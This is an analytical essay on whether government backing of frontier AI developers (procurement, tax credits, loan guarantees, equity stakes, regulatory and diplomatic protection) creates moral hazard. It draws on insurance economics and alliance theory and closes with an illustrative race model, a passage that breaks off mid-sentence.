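# State Backing of AI Developers and Moral Hazard in the Frontier Race

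## Why a state and an AI developer can be compared to allies

A frontier developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. Their models are general-purpose systems that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks, so a lead in building them matters to many industries and to armed forces. Governments have begun to support these companies with contracts, finance, and legal and diplomatic protection. State backing, broadly defined, is anything a government does that lowers a developer's losses or raises its gains. It raises the question of whether developers that count on protection take greater risks. Economists have long asked the same question about insurance, and scholars of international politics ask it about military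 alliances.

The question is somewhat urgent because the developers compete hard, and competition can turn into racing, where they develop faster or less carefully because a rival might get there first. A company that slows down alone may lose its place. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, recounts that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, he addressed the whole industry.

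Governments care who leads in AI because it affects their security, wealth and prestige. Singh and Reuel (2025) trace all three motives in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*. An executive order early in Donald Trump's second term made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost, despite American limits on chip exports to China. Chinese officials and media cited it as evidence that China could compete at the highest level. A company in that position is a national champion, meaning that its government treats its success as a national interest and favours it over rivals.

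Governments also have reason to care how carefully the leading developer works. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, but most such measures were still voluntary. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves how much care to take, and state backing might change what they decide.

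### Moral hazard and two things that resemble it

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. The usual example is car insurance, where most policies make the driver pay the first part of any claim because a driver with full cover may become more careless. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains that the problem arises when the driver's interests differ from the insurer's and the insurer cannot see everything the driver does. If it could, it would cover true accidents but not those caused by recklessness.

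The economist Richard Zeckhauser imagines a merchant shipping $1 million of goods with a 3 per cent chance of losing them. A safer shipping method would cut that chance to 2 per cent, saving $10,000 on average, so it is worth buying at any price below that. But if an insurer covers 80 per cent of any loss and cannot observe which method the merchant picks, the merchant's own saving falls to $2,000. If the safer method costs $5,000, the merchant will skip it, even though it would save the merchant and insurer more than that between them.

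In general, let a precaution cost c and reduce the chance of an accident by d. The accident would cost the firm L, and someone else bears a share s of that. The firm takes the precaution only if

c < (1 − s) × d × L

and every increase in s lowers the right-hand side. None of this requires bad character. The Incidental Economist's *Moral hazard* quotes the health economist Mark Pauly's remark of 1968 that the problem has "little to do with morality".

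Both of the Academy's conditions plausibly hold for a frontier developer. The developer gains from arriving first, while its government would bear part of the losses from a disaster. Its care is also hard to observe, so a government may not be able to tell whether a developer that has avoided disaster was careful or lucky. Singh and Reuel note that OpenAI declined to disclose the size, hardware or training data of GPT-4. Outside inspection would only partly help because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release.

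Adverse selection, in which the riskier parties are the ones who seek cover, can produce the same pattern of losses as moral hazard. In Zeckhauser's example, an insurer expects 1 per cent of fifty-year-olds to die within a year and charges $11 for each $1,000 of life cover. People who know that their own risk is nearer 3 per cent find this a bargain and buy it, while the very healthy stay away. The insurer may end up with costs of $20 instead of the $10 it planned for, even though nobody has become less careful. Likewise, a government that offers to share losses may attract the developers with the most dangerous plans. So a finding that backed developers run higher risks would not by itself establish moral hazard. One would also want to know whether the same developer behaved differently before it received backing.

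An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) gives the standard example of a factory that weighs its own costs and profits but ignores the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. Helbling treats moral hazard as one form of externality, and in both cases somebody else bears the cost. But ending the protection removes only the moral hazard. Suppose the loss of the merchant's ship would also do $500,000 of damage to a fishing coast. Cutting the chance of loss by one point is then worth $15,000 to society, but an uninsured merchant still values it at $10,000 and will turn down a precaution that costs $12,000. Because the merchant has no insurance, that refusal is not moral hazard. A developer with no government support would likewise neglect some harm to strangers, so only the extra neglect that comes with the support counts as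 moral hazard.

### Snyder's alliance dilemma

Alliances create a version of the same problem, with an adversary added. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) compares a military alliance to an insurance policy. In 1656, Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if an enemy attacked, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return. Like an insured driver, a state with such protection has less reason to be cautious. The riskier conduct that results is called emboldenment.

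In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described a protector's choice between firm and weak support for an ally. Firm support reassures the ally but may also make it more aggressive, which can lead to entrapment, where the ally draws the protector into a dispute against the protector's own interest. Weak support lowers this danger but raises the risk of abandonment, where the ally leaves or fails to give help that the protector had counted on. Snyder called the choice a dilemma because both options have unsatisfactory consequences, and credited the terms "entrapment" and "abandonment" to Michael Mandelbaum (1981).

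The choice is also harder because the adversary hears the same promise as the ally. A firm, explicit commitment gives a protector leverage over the adversary, whereas a vague one gives it leverage over the ally, because the protector can threaten to stay out of a conflict. Snyder identified four aims that a protector has to balance: restraining the ally, not alienating it, deterring the opponent, and not provoking it.

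Governments have responded with many kinds of promise. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson counts 259 deterrent alliances formed between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 74 committed the protector to fight whatever the circumstances, 139 did so only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 left the obligation ambiguous. In its 1954 treaty with the Chinese Nationalists, for instance, the United States pledged to defend Taiwan but stayed vague about small islands close to the mainland, from which the Nationalists might have provoked a war.

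Emboldenment is not always a cost, however. In the model of Benson and colleagues, a challenger threatens a state that holds something worth 1. The state can give up a portion x, or it can fight, with a probability p of losing everything, a cost of war c, and aid θ from its ally. Fighting leaves it with 1 − p − c + θ on average and yielding leaves it with 1 − x, so it fights whenever

c < x − p + θ

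Each unit of promised aid raises the cost of war that the protected state will accept by one unit, which is moral hazard. But the challenger can make the same calculation and may decide not to threaten the state, in which case the protector never has to provide the aid. This argument probably applies to some of a developer's troubles and not to others. A foreign regulator considering a fine against a backed company can foresee a fight and hold off. But deterrence does not stop a model from malfunctioning, so it does not offset a loss of care about accidents.

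Banka's *Dangerous allies* relates the charge that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania provoke Russia because they trust the United States to come to their aid. Yet RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case of entrapment, in which the United States went to war for a partner that its own commitment had emboldened. They have found cases of entanglement, in which a protector fights to keep its reputation for honouring commitments, or comes to see an ally's interests as its own. Entanglement contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. The lack of known entrapment cases might mean that the fear is exaggerated, or that precautions work, since the United States has knowingly allied with states that posed the risk and has tried to limit it.

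### The same terms for a state and a developer

In this comparison, the backing state is the protector and the backed developer is the ally. The adversary may be a rival developer, the government behind that rival, or a foreign regulator or court.

| Term | Between allied states | Between a backing state and a backed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | A pledge to fight for the ally | Support that the developer expects to last even if things go badly |
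| Emboldenment | The ally provokes an enemy it would otherwise have avoided | The developer tests less, releases sooner or defies a foreign authority because it has backing |
| Entrapment | The protector fights over a stake it does not share | The government takes up a company's quarrel against its own interest |
| Abandonment | The ally changes sides, leaves the alliance or fails to give the help expected of it | The developer withholds service or moves away, or the government drops the developer |

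Snyder uses "abandonment" broadly, to cover realignment and withdrawal as well as broken obligations. A developer therefore abandons a state if it moves to another country, or if it stays but refuses service.

The state is clearly the stronger party, but it has less freedom than it appears to. Snyder observed that a strong ally depends little on its partner's help but may still depend on the partner indirectly, because it cannot let the partner fall to the adversary. Similarly, a government could probably manage without any single developer's models, but it would find it much harder to accept a rival power gaining those models and the people who build them. A developer that knows this has some leverage over the government.

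Singh and Reuel sort these influences into four modes. They define power as the ability of a state or a company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. A state can reinforce a company's power, for example by giving it priority access to chips and electricity, or undermine it with audits, fines or export controls. A company can reinforce a state's power by supplying military or surveillance tools, or undermine it by resisting regulation or threatening to relocate. All four modes may occur between the same government and company in the same year. State backing, in the sense used here, falls under the first. Singh and Reuel illustrate each mode with one case, and they acknowledge that their scheme does not measure how much power shifts and leaves out the countermoves each side makes in response. The main reason for using Snyder's dilemma here is that it is mostly about these countermoves.

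### Where the comparison strains

Unlike a protector in an alliance, a state that backs an AI developer makes the laws its developer must follow. It can demand inspections, levy fines or hold up a release. On paper this is a great advantage, because these powers directly address hidden conduct, the second of the Academy's conditions. It is less certain whether a government will use them against a company whose success it has adopted as its own. The developer also has to fear its protector in a way that few allies do, because the state that protects it can also coerce it.

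A state and an AI developer also have no treaty. A procurement contract fixes a price and a service, but it does not normally settle what a government will do if the company causes a disaster or falls out with a foreign power. The closest parallel among states is a quasi-ally, a term Defense Priorities, an American think tank, uses for a country that has no formal guarantee but may wrongly believe it has one, and so may neglect its own security or provoke its enemies. An expectation of rescue that no law or contract promises is an implicit guarantee. It can change a developer's conduct even if the government never meant to give it, so the developer's beliefs may matter more than what is in any document. Such beliefs are easier to hold because a government can improvise a rescue after the loss, whereas Snyder's account of why states ally in peacetime assumed that they would have no time to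 form an alliance once war began.

Unlike a country, a company can move. Singh and Reuel list relocation among the ways a company may escape a state's oversight, and add that the threat alone may be enough to deter strict rules. They present this as a possibility and do not measure how often it works. Leaving is expensive for a developer with data centres, staff and government customers in one place, so its threat to leave is weaker than that of a company with fewer ties.

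Finally, Snyder's protector and ally face a common adversary, while backed developers may be one another's fiercest competitors. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, reports that the American government plans to name more than two dozen AI national champions, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad. A government with several champions can let one of them fail, which should weaken any single company's confidence in a rescue. It can also replace a supplier that withdraws. But it cannot side with one champion against another without abandoning one of them, and a shock that hit all of them at once would leave it with no substitute.

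## What state backing consists of and which losses it covers

A government can let some developers fail more easily than others, depending on its relationship with them. If a developer is only a supplier, the government can buy elsewhere when it fails. If the developer is state-owned, the government appoints its managers and, as its owner, bears its losses. A national champion has the government's favour but usually has private owners. A government can also own part of a firm that is not state-owned. The American government, for example, holds 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and so shares in its gains and losses.

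A company can also be "too big to fail", meaning that its collapse would hurt the economy so badly that the government would not allow it, as Daleep Singh, a former American deputy national security adviser, explains in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. Such a company need not be a champion. A government may rescue an ordinary mortgage lender, and it may favour a promising laboratory whose collapse would hurt hardly anyone outside it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that competition with China is merging the two ideas, because it makes American AI firms "too strategically important" to fail.

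A frontier developer can incur at least four kinds of loss that matter here: it can run out of cash and go bankrupt, owe damages to people harmed in an accident, face penalties from a regulator or court for breaking a rule, or lose customers at home or abroad. No form of state backing covers all four losses, and some forms cover none of them.

### Contracts, subsidies and cheap inputs

The simplest way for a state to back an AI developer is to buy from it. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks by itself. The Pentagon may spend less than that, and even the full amount is small beside the companies' costs. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, as Warren (2026), a Democratic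 senator, pointed out in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman. That is about $75 million a day, so the full $200 million would have covered less than three days of losses.

The Pentagon has since added AI suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced that eight companies had agreed to deploy their AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some were already on contract and others were still finalising details, so the announcement did not mean that all eight were being paid. DW reported that Anthropic was absent because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use.

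A contract of this kind protects a developer against part of the risk of losing markets, because it brings in a large customer and may reassure others. It does not cover fines or damages after an accident. The customer can also leave, as Anthropic's absence suggests. If the Pentagon would drop a supplier whose model caused a disaster, the contract gives that supplier more to lose.

Subsidies lower a developer's costs instead of adding to its sales. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked the White House's science office to help extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI server makers, and electrical equipment such as transformers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) puts the credit at 35 per cent. If the whole cost qualified, a developer building a $1 billion data centre would get $350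 million back and have $650 million of its own at stake.

The government would pay that $350 million whether the data centre made a profit or stood idle. The credit therefore gives a developer a reason to build more, since it bears only 65 per cent of the cost of a data centre that nobody turns out to need, but no reason to test its models less. Lehane was open about wanting to encourage building, and argued that a wider credit would "de-risk early investment" and draw in private capital.

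Much of the letter was about electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. Lehane urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts a year. He also asked for quicker permits and a national reserve of copper, aluminium and other raw materials. Cheap power would help steelworks and hospitals as well as AI companies, so it is a weak way to create a national champion. It would also lower a developer's costs in both good and bad years.

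### Guarantees and the OpenAI "backstop"

An explicit loan guarantee is a government's promise, in a law or contract, to repay a lender only if the borrower cannot. The lender takes less risk, so it will lend more at a lower interest rate. Suppose a lender would normally lend $600 million against $1 billion of chips, but will lend $900 million with a government guarantee. The developer's owners then have to put in $100 million of their own money instead of $400 million. If the venture fails, they lose a quarter as much, and the government covers whatever the lender cannot recover by selling the chips.

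Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a conference on 5 November 2025 that a backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more for a given amount of equity, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered, "Exactly." She added that the American government understood AI to be "almost a national strategic asset".

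Late the same day Friar withdrew the remark. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point, which was that industry and government had to build capacity together. Axios later called her suggestion "misunderstood", but she had confirmed it when the interviewer asked.

On 6 November Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". On the same day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace one that failed (Dataconomy, *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal*, 2025). He said the government was focusing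 instead on making permits and power easier to get, which in effect would lower the industry's costs without insuring it. On 7 November other officials said they had no plans to consider a backstop (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Warren did not think this settled the matter, and on 18 November she wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked whether anyone in the administration had prepared "an explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI firm. Sacks had still not replied when she wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026. She noted in that letter that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would gain a great deal.

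Warren's reading of OpenAI's requests is partly right. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, a description that fits OpenAI. But in the October letter, Lehane asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers and for suppliers of grid equipment and raw materials. The request that named data centres was for the tax credit. In her November letter, Warren presents those guarantees as something that could prop up OpenAI's "risky investments in commercial data centers". The guarantees would help those investments only indirectly, by making transformers and cables quicker to get. A guarantee on a transformer factory's loans would cover losses to the factory's lenders but not to OpenAI's.

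### Whether OpenAI already has an implicit guarantee

An official refusal rules out an explicit guarantee for now, but it does less to remove an implicit one, because lenders and managers may not believe the refusal.

Several facts might lead them to expect a rescue. Warren puts OpenAI's spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, against annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2025, and the company does not expect to make a profit until 2030. She calculates a gap of up to $300 billion between the commitments and the revenue that OpenAI hopes to earn from 2028 to 2033. The figure is rough because it leaves out about $90 billion of revenue forecast for 2026 and 2027, which would shrink the gap, and all of OpenAI's other costs, which would widen it. OpenAI's partners have also borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so other companies carry much of the risk.

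According to Daleep Singh, companies such as Microsoft and Meta buy chips partly because they fear being left behind. If OpenAI stumbled, that fear would fade and they would order fewer chips. Chips also serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so a drop in demand would make the collateral worth less and leave lenders with bad debts. He thinks as much as half of the spending on AI equipment that was lifting American growth could stop.

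Sacks's argument has a problem, because OpenAI's rivals may depend on the same lenders and the same confidence. Daleep Singh still doubts that OpenAI is too big to fail, because he does not believe the government would step in. He may be right, but he is predicting a political decision that nobody has yet had to make.

Warren goes further. Her November letter suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that the government would have no choice but to pay. Matt Calkins, the head of the software company Appian, made a similar charge to Quartz, saying that OpenAI had struck deals with so many partners that they would not want it to fail. Both cite the pattern of deals as evidence, but a fast-growing company without profits would produce the same pattern if it simply took money wherever it could find it. The motive matters little for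 moral hazard, because a developer that became entangled by accident would still be tempted to take less care if it expected a rescue.

### Equity stakes

In 2026 the discussion turned from guarantees to ownership. On 5 June Donald Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making the public partners in an AI "revolution". Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made much the same case days earlier (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By the next day there were reports of talks about a stake in OpenAI, but the two sides had reportedly settled no details (Chen 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*).

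On 2 July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a Reuters account of a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company and had proposed that other American AI firms do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the other firms would agree. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) said the shares would go to American sovereign funds (government-owned investment funds). Anthropic does not seem to have followed OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported on 6 July that the company had held no such talks with the White House.

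In an interview with *TIME* published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Trump put the government's gain on its Intel shares at about $60 billion. Trump announced no deal with any developer in the interview.

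If the government bought new shares in a developer, the company would gain cash that could absorb losses. Under the reported offer, however, OpenAI would give its shares away and receive nothing. Shareholders also have no duty to pay a company's debts, damages or fines. By itself, then, a donated stake would cover none of OpenAI's losses, and it would cost the existing owners 5 per cent of their gains.

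OpenAI might get goodwill in return. The stake would also expose the government to falls in OpenAI's value. At the $500 billion valuation that Quartz gave for OpenAI in November 2025, 5 per cent would be worth $25 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would then cost the government $2.5 billion on paper, and a bankruptcy would cost it the whole stake. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this regulatory conflict. Equal stakes in every leading developer would remove the temptation to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but the government would still be tempted to regulate all of them too leniently.

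An owner, however, can ask questions that a customer cannot, and may learn more about how carefully a company works. How much it learns depends on the rights attached to its shares, which the reports do not describe.

### Protection from rules, lawsuits and foreign governments

A government can also help a developer by not regulating it, or by stopping others from regulating it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, but it never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects the requests that companies sent to the White House two months before the vote. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and complained of a "patchwork" of state rules. Anthropic asked officials to find and remove regulatory and procedural barriers to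 rapid deployment.

Such relief comes in two kinds, which affect care differently. Lifting a rule that requires developers to test models before release saves all of them money, careful or not, and those that tested only because they had to will probably stop. Protection from fines and damages is insurance in the strict sense, because it benefits only developers that have broken a rule or harmed someone.

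The ban on state laws would have removed whatever penalties those laws imposed. It is less clear that such federal intervention would reach accident liability. Wu points out in *Techno-Federalism* that in the United States tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, belongs to the states, as do contract and property law. To shield a developer from accident claims, Congress would have to displace tort law as well as the newer AI statutes. A developer could get everything Google asked for and still be sued by accident victims.

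Diplomatic protection covers losses abroad. A foreign regulator can fine a developer, restrict its product or shut it out of the market, and the developer's government can press the regulator to hold back. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri counts this among several American efforts to push allies towards lighter rules. Such pressure can spare a developer foreign penalties and lost sales, but it does not rescue a company that is running out of money.

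The same government can also close markets. The AI Now Institute describes American limits on chip exports as "a double-edged sword" for the industry, because they hold back Chinese rivals but also deprive Nvidia and Oracle of customers.

### Race rhetoric as a shield

Companies and officials often justify this protection by pointing to a race with China, and critics argue that this justification itself protects the companies. The AI Now Institute argues that the race gives American firms their government's patronage and lets them present any call for accountability as harmful to the national interest. Industry groups used the argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. The institute argues that since about 2023 the race has become a justification for direct investment, subsidies and export controls as well as the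 absence of rules.

Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds examples of it from well before the current boom. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, described American technology companies as a key asset for the country and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri says the argument depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that a faster and less regulated country ends up more secure. He challenges the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He challenges the second with research on environmental regulation, which generally finds that rules have small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encourage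 cleaner technology.

Defenders of light regulation reply that a lead is real and can be lost through regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulations. Altman told the Senate he favoured sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned Congress of grave dangers from AI within a few years, and also argued that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar whom Abiri himself quotes, lends their side some support by arguing that China's lenient rules may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over European and American competitors.

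The shrinking gap supports Abiri's argument less than he supposes. If the American lead is only a few months, a rule that delays a release by that long could erase it. The figures are evidence against the claim that speed brings lasting safety, but they do not show that delay is harmless. The environmental comparison is also imperfect, because a carmaker that brings out a cleaner engine a year late can still sell it, whereas a developer may believe that coming second is worth very little. Much depends on how long a particular rule would delay a developer, which general arguments about regulation cannot establish. Publishing a safety plan may take weeks of staff time, while getting a licence before each release could take much longer.

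Invoking the race with China has also not reliably protected developers from government control. The ban on state laws failed even though its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals, and OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government lifted the curbs on Anthropic on 30 June. A developer that describes its model as a strategic asset gives the government a reason to spare it from rules, but equally a reason to control who may use the model.

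### Champions in China and Europe

China's leaders speak of AI in similar terms. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called it a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, while also warning of "unprecedented risks". The clearest sign of leniency is in the generative AI rules China issued in July 2023. According to Abiri, regulators dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that companies could not realistically meet. They kept security assessments, algorithm filing, and the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values". The changes therefore spared Chinese developers some costs before launch but still left them exposed to political penalties afterward.

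DeepSeek is the closest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI or Anthropic. Singh and Reuel describe how officials embraced its success, but official praise alone does not cover a company's losses. Abiri cautions that policy debates in Beijing are opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from speeches and successive drafts of rules. DeepSeek may or may not have an implicit guarantee that outsiders cannot see. Wu adds that local governments play a large part in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it, so a Chinese developer may have more than one government protector.

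European backing has so far gone mainly into facilities. The AI Now Institute reports that the European Commission has turned public supercomputers towards training large models and has announced a €20 billion initiative for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI training chips. President Emmanuel Macron announced about €110 billion of investment pledges for French AI in February 2025, though these are not the same as state spending. Mistral, a developer based in Paris, is the usual candidate for a European champion. Access to public computing would lower Mistral's costs, as it would any other user's, but would not repay its lenders if the company failed. The institute notes that the European sums are small beside private investment plans in the United States.

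### Which forms are insurance and which are income

A small change to the earlier formula separates the two. As before, a precaution costs c and cuts the chance of an accident by d, and an accident would cost the developer L. Now suppose the government gives the developer a if there is no accident and b if there is one. The developer takes the precaution only if

c < d × (L + a − b)

If the government gives the same amount whether or not there is an accident, a and b cancel out, and the backing is only income. If it gives more after an accident, b is larger than a, so the right-hand side shrinks, and the backing is insurance. The formula in the previous section is the case where a is zero and b is a share s of the loss.

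If an accident would cost a developer $1 billion, a precaution that cuts its chance by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer without state backing. A flat grant of $200 million does not change that value. A promise to pay the developer $800 million only after an accident reduces it to $2 million. A contract that brings in $200 million of profit, and that the government would cancel after an accident, raises it to $12 million. The same calculation applies to a bankruptcy, a fine or a lost market.

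| Form of backing | Recent example | Loss it covers | What it leaves with the developer | Insurance or income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Pentagon awards of July 2025, up to $200 million each | Lost markets, in part | Bankruptcy, damages, penalties | Income |
| Subsidies and cheap inputs | The 35 per cent tax credit that OpenAI wants for data centres | Part of the cost of a failed project | Damages, penalties, lost markets | Income, though it also shares the risk of overbuilding |
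| Loans and explicit guarantees | The "backstop" of November 2025, which the White House refused | Bankruptcy, mainly for the lenders | The owners' own stake, damages, penalties | Insurance |
| Implicit guarantee | The belief that OpenAI is too big to fail | Bankruptcy from any cause | Unknown, since nobody has promised anything | Insurance, if managers or lenders believe in it |
| Equity stake | The reported offer of 5 per cent of OpenAI | None, unless the government pays for new shares | Nearly everything | Neither, but it may encourage belief in a rescue |
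| Protection from rules or liability | The failed ban on state AI laws | Penalties, and damages if the law caps them | Bankruptcy, lost markets | Income if it lifts testing rules; insurance if it lifts fines or damages |
| Diplomatic protection | American pressure on allies over AI rules | Foreign penalties and lost foreign markets | Bankruptcy, damages at home | Insurance against foreign sanctions; otherwise income |

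The state backing that American developers have demonstrably received is mostly income from government contracts. The White House refused the explicit guarantee, the proposed ban on state laws failed, and the equity stakes remained under discussion. Anyone who argues that state backing already causes moral hazard therefore has to rely heavily on the implicit guarantee, which is the hardest form of backing to observe.

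Most of the insurance under discussion also has no direct effect on safety, because it covers losses other than those from accidents. A guarantee on loans for chips encourages a developer to build too much. It would make the developer less careful about accidents only if an accident could bankrupt the company and the government would then rescue it. An accident could certainly be large enough to do that. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most their $500 billion, and the remaining $1.5 trillion would fall on the victims or the public. This limited liability protects the shareholders of every company, with or without government support. A rescue would also spare the owners part of the $500 billion. Sacks ruled out a bailout during an argument about how to pay for data centres, but after an accident a government might decide differently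 about a company whose models its armed forces used every day.

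## How backing changes the care a racing developer takes

The merchant who turned down a safer shipping method had an insurer but no competitors, whereas a frontier developer has several, and one of them may overtake it while it tests a model. Taking care therefore lowers a developer's chance of winning as well as requiring money. State backing can change both what a developer gives up by taking care and what it would lose in an accident.

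### An illustrative race between two developers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate anything. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as leadership of the market. Each chooses a level of care, c, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for every useful precaution. (In the earlier formulas, c was the cost of a single precaution.) Precautions take time, so a developer that takes less care than its rival is more likely to win:

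chance of the prize = 0.5 + 0.2 × (rival's care − own care)

It is also more likely to have an accident. The probability is 0.2 × (1 − c)², which is 20 per cent with no care and zero with full care. An accident costs the developer that causes it 200, and the state pays a share f of that. On average the developer can expect

100 × [0.5 + 0.2 × (rival's care − c)] − 200 × (1 − f) × 0.2 × (1 − c)²

Each unit of extra care costs the developer 20 through a lower chance of the prize. It saves 80 × (1 − f) × (1 − c) through a lower risk of accident, a saving that shrinks as the developer becomes more careful. The developer stops adding care when the saving has fallen to 20, so

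1 − c = 0.25 / (1 − f)

With no cover from the state, the developer's care is 0.75 and the risk of an accident is 1.25 per cent. If the state pays half, care falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 5 per cent. If it pays three quarters, the developer takes no care and the risk is 20 per cent.

Each developer's best level of care does not depend on its rival's. When both have half cover, they cut their care equally, so each still wins half the time. Both end up worse off than they would be without state backing, because each developer's own expected accident losses rise from 2.5 to 5, which lowers its expected payoff from 47.5 to 45. The state expects to pay another 5 for each developer.

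Each developer still has a reason to want the cover. A developer that alone has cover wins 55 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 50, while its rival's is only 42.5. The rival can raise its payoff back to 45 by obtaining cover too. If two governments each protect a national champion, both may pay for accidents without making either champion more likely to win.

The example simplifies a great deal by assuming that an accident hurts no one but the developer that caused it and does not stop that developer from collecting the prize.

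### The prize effect

In the example so far, the state has only paid for accidents, but most of the backing that American developers have received is contracts. Suppose the state covers no losses but promises the winner enough government business to make the prize worth 200. Each unit of care now lowers the developer's expected winnings by 40, so it chooses a care level of 0.5. The risk of an accident is then 5 per cent, the same as when the state covers half the losses.

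The prize effect is the extra risk a developer takes because backing makes winning more valuable. It is not moral hazard, because the developer would still bear the full loss of 200 after an accident. A government that refused every bailout could therefore still make its developers less careful by making winning more valuable.

State income leaves a developer's care unchanged only if the developer receives it whether or not it wins the race. A contract that goes to whoever has the best model is part of the prize. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards went to four rivals at once and were small compared with the companies' costs, so they probably added little to the prize. A promise to buy from a single winner would add more.

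### The lead effect

Backing can also put one developer so far ahead that a delay hardly affects its chance of winning, and the extra care it then takes is called the lead effect. In the example, this lowers the 0.2 in the formula for the prize. If that number falls to 0.1, with no cover and a prize of 100, care rises to 0.875 and the risk of an accident drops to about 0.3 per cent.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. In the study, 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round a participant chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending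 on the group.

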